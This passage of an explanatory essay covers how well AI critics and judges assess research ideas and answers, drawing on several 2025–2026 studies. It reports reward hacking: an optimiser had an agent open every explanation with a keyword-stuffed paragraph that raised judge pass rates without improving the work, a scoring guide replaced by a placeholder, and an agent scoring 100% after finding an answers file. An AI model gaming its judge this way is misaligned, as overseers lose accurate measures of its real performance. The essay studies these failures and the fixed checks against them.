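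These results show that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but they are weak evidence of how well the tournament ranks them, because the drug candidates and liver targets came from the top of the ranking and then passed human review. If the same oncologists had picked five drugs from an unranked list, perhaps three of those would have worked too. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly limits the claim to candidates supported by cell experiments under expert guidance. To test the ranking, researchers would have to also test some low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory, without telling the people running the experiments how each one was ranked.

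### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well ratings of ideas predict results. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, all about ways of prompting language models. An AI agent had come up with 24 of them and people with the other 19. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea within their preferred topics, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

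The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and did some selecting itself. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked ideas in a Swiss tournament, which pairs entries with similar records so far.

The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
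|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ones on all four scores. They went from ahead to behind on every score, though with only 43 ideas the final differences were not significant. It is therefore well established that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but uncertain whether the AI ideas were actually worse.

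Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Researchers spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups of ideas similar ratings for the code and for faithfulness to the original idea. Si and colleagues also let the researchers change only details of the experiments, such as datasets and baselines.

#### What reviewers could not see

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One reviewer wrote that the outcome of an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that there might be no paper if the method failed. After execution, almost every reviewer discussed the results, and many noticed problems that nobody had raised before, including missing baselines and heavy compute requirements.

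A careful critic could have found some of these problems in the proposal. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six AI ideas included human evaluations, for example by native speakers of several languages, but the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. A reviewer had singled out one of the planned human evaluations as a possible major contribution. The study's conclusions held without these six ideas, but they show how a proposal can score well by including work that nobody will do. A critic could object that such a plan doesn't fit the budget.

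Even a careful critic could not have known from the proposal whether the method beats existing ones. The raters in this study were human experts, so extending the finding to AI critics is an inference, but an AI critic that reads only the proposal lacks the same information. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers emphasize technical validity more, and novelty less, than experts do. An AI critic might therefore catch more of the missing baselines but still be unable to predict which experiment will succeed. A model trained on the results of many past experiments might do better, and Si and colleagues suggest building one.

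#### How much a weak rating is worth

Among the AI ideas, effectiveness ratings from before and after execution had a correlation of only 0.17, and overall scores had a correlation of −0.09. With 24 ideas, these figures are very uncertain. The true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere between −0.25 and 0.54.

Suppose the correlation between ratings and outcomes really is 0.17 and both are normally distributed. Picking the top-rated of 10 ideas then improves the expected outcome by 0.26 standard deviations over a random pick, and picking the top-rated of 100 improves it by 0.43. Carrying out two random ideas and keeping the better one improves it by 0.56, though the second experiment takes another hundred hours of work. If the correlation were 0.5, picking the top-rated of 10 would improve it by 0.77, more than the second experiment does. Whether to spend money on critics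 or on experiments therefore depends on this correlation, which hardly anyone has measured for their own critic.

### Best-of-n with a rubric

Results look much better on tasks where someone has written down what a good answer contains. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 400 open-ended questions, half medical and half scientific, each with its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A criterion might require an answer about iron supplements to mention their side effects.

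Two small proposers, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, wrote up to 40 answers to each question without access to the rubric. A judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used the rubric to score each answer from 0 to 100. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the highest-scoring answer on every criterion. The selected answers beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of proposer, judge, subject and pool size. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with a pool of 4 answers to 17.2 points with a pool of 40.

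The gain came from selection, since the average answer in the pool stayed about as good as a single answer. From n = 4 to n = 40, the gain grew by a factor of 2.2, which is about what one would expect from a judge whose errors don't get worse in larger pools. For comparison, the expected maximum of 40 draws from a normal distribution is 2.1 times as far above the average as the expected maximum of 4 draws. There is no sign of overoptimisation up to n = 40.

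#### What the grader leaves open

The grader was a different model from the judge, but it used the same rubric. If a rubric for a medical question omits a dangerous drug interaction, both models may fail to penalize an answer that ignores it. The experiment shows that a judge can find answers that a stronger model will grade well on the rubric, but not that a doctor would prefer those answers or that patients would be better off.

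One of the judges also belonged to the same model family as the grader. This can't explain the whole result, because the Qwen judge's choices were also better than single answers. A more serious worry is that GPT-OSS-120B was also the "gold" judge that a trained proposer fooled in Liu and colleagues' experiment. However, 40 draws from an untrained model are unlikely to contain a similar trick.

The rubric supplies much of the information the judge would otherwise need, but nobody can list in advance the points that a successful new research idea will contain. Zhang and colleagues did test one situation closer to this, in which the judge scored unfinished answers by how promising they looked and the proposer continued only from the highest-scoring ones. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter proposer scored 55.1 on its own and between 40.5 and 54.8 with the judge steering it, depending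 on the judge and the number of continuations. On the medical questions, steering mostly helped, by as much as 13.8 points for the same proposer. Writing in fragments may have caused part of the harm, but even with the rubric, the judge chose much less dependably among partial answers than among finished ones.

### Wording that pleases the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) covers several months of running agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. An optimiser model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored better, so proposers could adapt to the judge of this open-ended work without any change to model weights.

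In the clearest case, the agent had to flag faulty contract clauses and explain each decision. A judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser found that this judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and had the agent begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the rise was entirely judge hacking, and the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. Most of the compliance test sets held fewer than 20 cases, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

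The gains Zhang and colleagues measured do not conflict with this. Their proposers had no access to the judge's scores or rubric, and each answer was sampled independently. Wahi's optimiser was told which explanations failed and could try again, so it was able to learn the judge's tendencies. Co-Scientist falls between these two cases because it summarises recurring criticism.

#### Six rounds of calibration

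Wahi also tried rewriting the instructions of a different judge, which rated code on a five-point scale, so the results don't show whether better instructions would have stopped the keyword trick. The test set had 54 code directories with reference scores, and the judge matched 25 of those scores exactly in the first round. Over four more rounds, Wahi added stricter definitions, upper limits on scores for known defects and an instruction to verify step by step, but the number of exact matches stayed between 23 and 25.

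In the sixth round, Wahi kept the scoring criteria the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score. Matches with the reference scores rose to 28 of 54 directories, and the average error fell from 0.67 points in the first round to 0.57. Wahi concludes that a judge has to follow a rule about the order of its output but can ignore advice about what to value. The evidence is thin, because the number of matches differed by only a few directories between rounds, and 39 of the reference scores came from another model, which the team had tuned to agree with senior engineers.

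Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In 12 of 16 comparisons, training produced the best proposers when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The advantage was greatest with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and the researchers suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. Wahi used a recent frontier model, whose reasons are more likely to be sound. The best order may therefore depend on how good the judge is at criticism, and a developer would have to test which order works best with a given judge.

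### Fixed checks

Wahi's main recommendation is never to accept a change on a model's approval alone, because an optimiser can learn to persuade a model, while persuasion has no effect on simple programmed rules. In Wahi's system, a change must pass these rules before a model reviews it, and the model can't overrule a rejection.

The rules limit how many instructions and examples a change may add. They also check the new text for commands to read files or run programs, and check that the output still has the right format. The format check addresses an early failure in which the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default score of 3 for each. This lowered the measured error because most human scores were close to 3.

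Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, such as one whose answer key treats an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract. An agent once scored 100% on 47 cases, including this one, after finding a file with the answers. Without access to files, it scored 68%.

Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the programmed rules and the reviewing model, and were caught only when the system reran the agent and its results got worse. In one case the pass rate dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reruns used a set of test cases with known answers, which played much the same role as the validator in RLAC.

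The checks would probably not have caught the keyword trick. The stock paragraph broke no rule about format or length. Running the agent again would have confirmed the improvement, because the same judge would have scored the new explanations. Keeping some cases hidden from the optimiser wouldn't have helped, since the judge rewards the same keywords on every case. A separate measure of whether the agent flagged the right clauses exposed the trick. Wahi lists the underlying weakness, a judge that looks for particular phrases in an explanation, among the problems that have no programmed check.

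#### Checks on a research idea

Programs can check some parts of a research proposal, such as whether a dataset exists, whether a drug is on the approved list, or whether the estimated cost fits the budget. These checks would have caught the missing dataset and perhaps the unaffordable evaluations in the ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out. Programs can't establish that an idea is original or that it will work.

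Wahi proposes, but has not tested, a way to combine critics with fixed rules. One model would argue for a high score and another against it. If the second proved a serious defect, such as a memory leak, a rule would cap the score however well the first had argued. For research ideas, the cap could apply if the critic proved that a necessary dataset was missing. A judge would still have to decide whether the critic had proved its point.

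A developer can also test a critic by adding published ideas to the pool, or proposals for experiments that failed but were never published. Gottweis and colleagues used published ideas to test their reflection agent. A critic that ranks either kind highly is unreliable. Unpublished failures test judgment better, because a critic with a search engine can recognise a published idea without assessing it.

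### Learning from late results

The surest way to assess a critic of research ideas is to record its scores, carry out a sample of ideas from across the ranking, and compare the scores with the outcomes. However, the 43 projects in the study by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours. If a critic's scores had a true correlation of 0.2 with outcomes, a study would need about 190 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or close to 20,000 hours at the same rate. Correcting a critic also requires completed projects. Envelope sampling repaired a judge of clinical notes with eight labels, but eight labels for research ideas would take more than 800 hours.

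Si and colleagues released their data, so anyone can have a new critic rank the same proposals. But a current model's training data may include the outcomes, since several of the projects later became papers. Coding agents that run experiments on their own would make proposals easier to test in fields where an experiment is a computer program, but would help much less in medicine.

Early results can also mislead. In Co-Scientist's tests, the drug binimetinib strongly inhibited three of four leukaemia cell lines, at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. An earlier clinical trial had found that the drug alone did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments or returned after them. Co-Scientist had suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients, a group that trial did not include. A critic trained to predict the cell results would have scored the drug highly, but finding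 out whether it helps newly diagnosed patients would take another trial.
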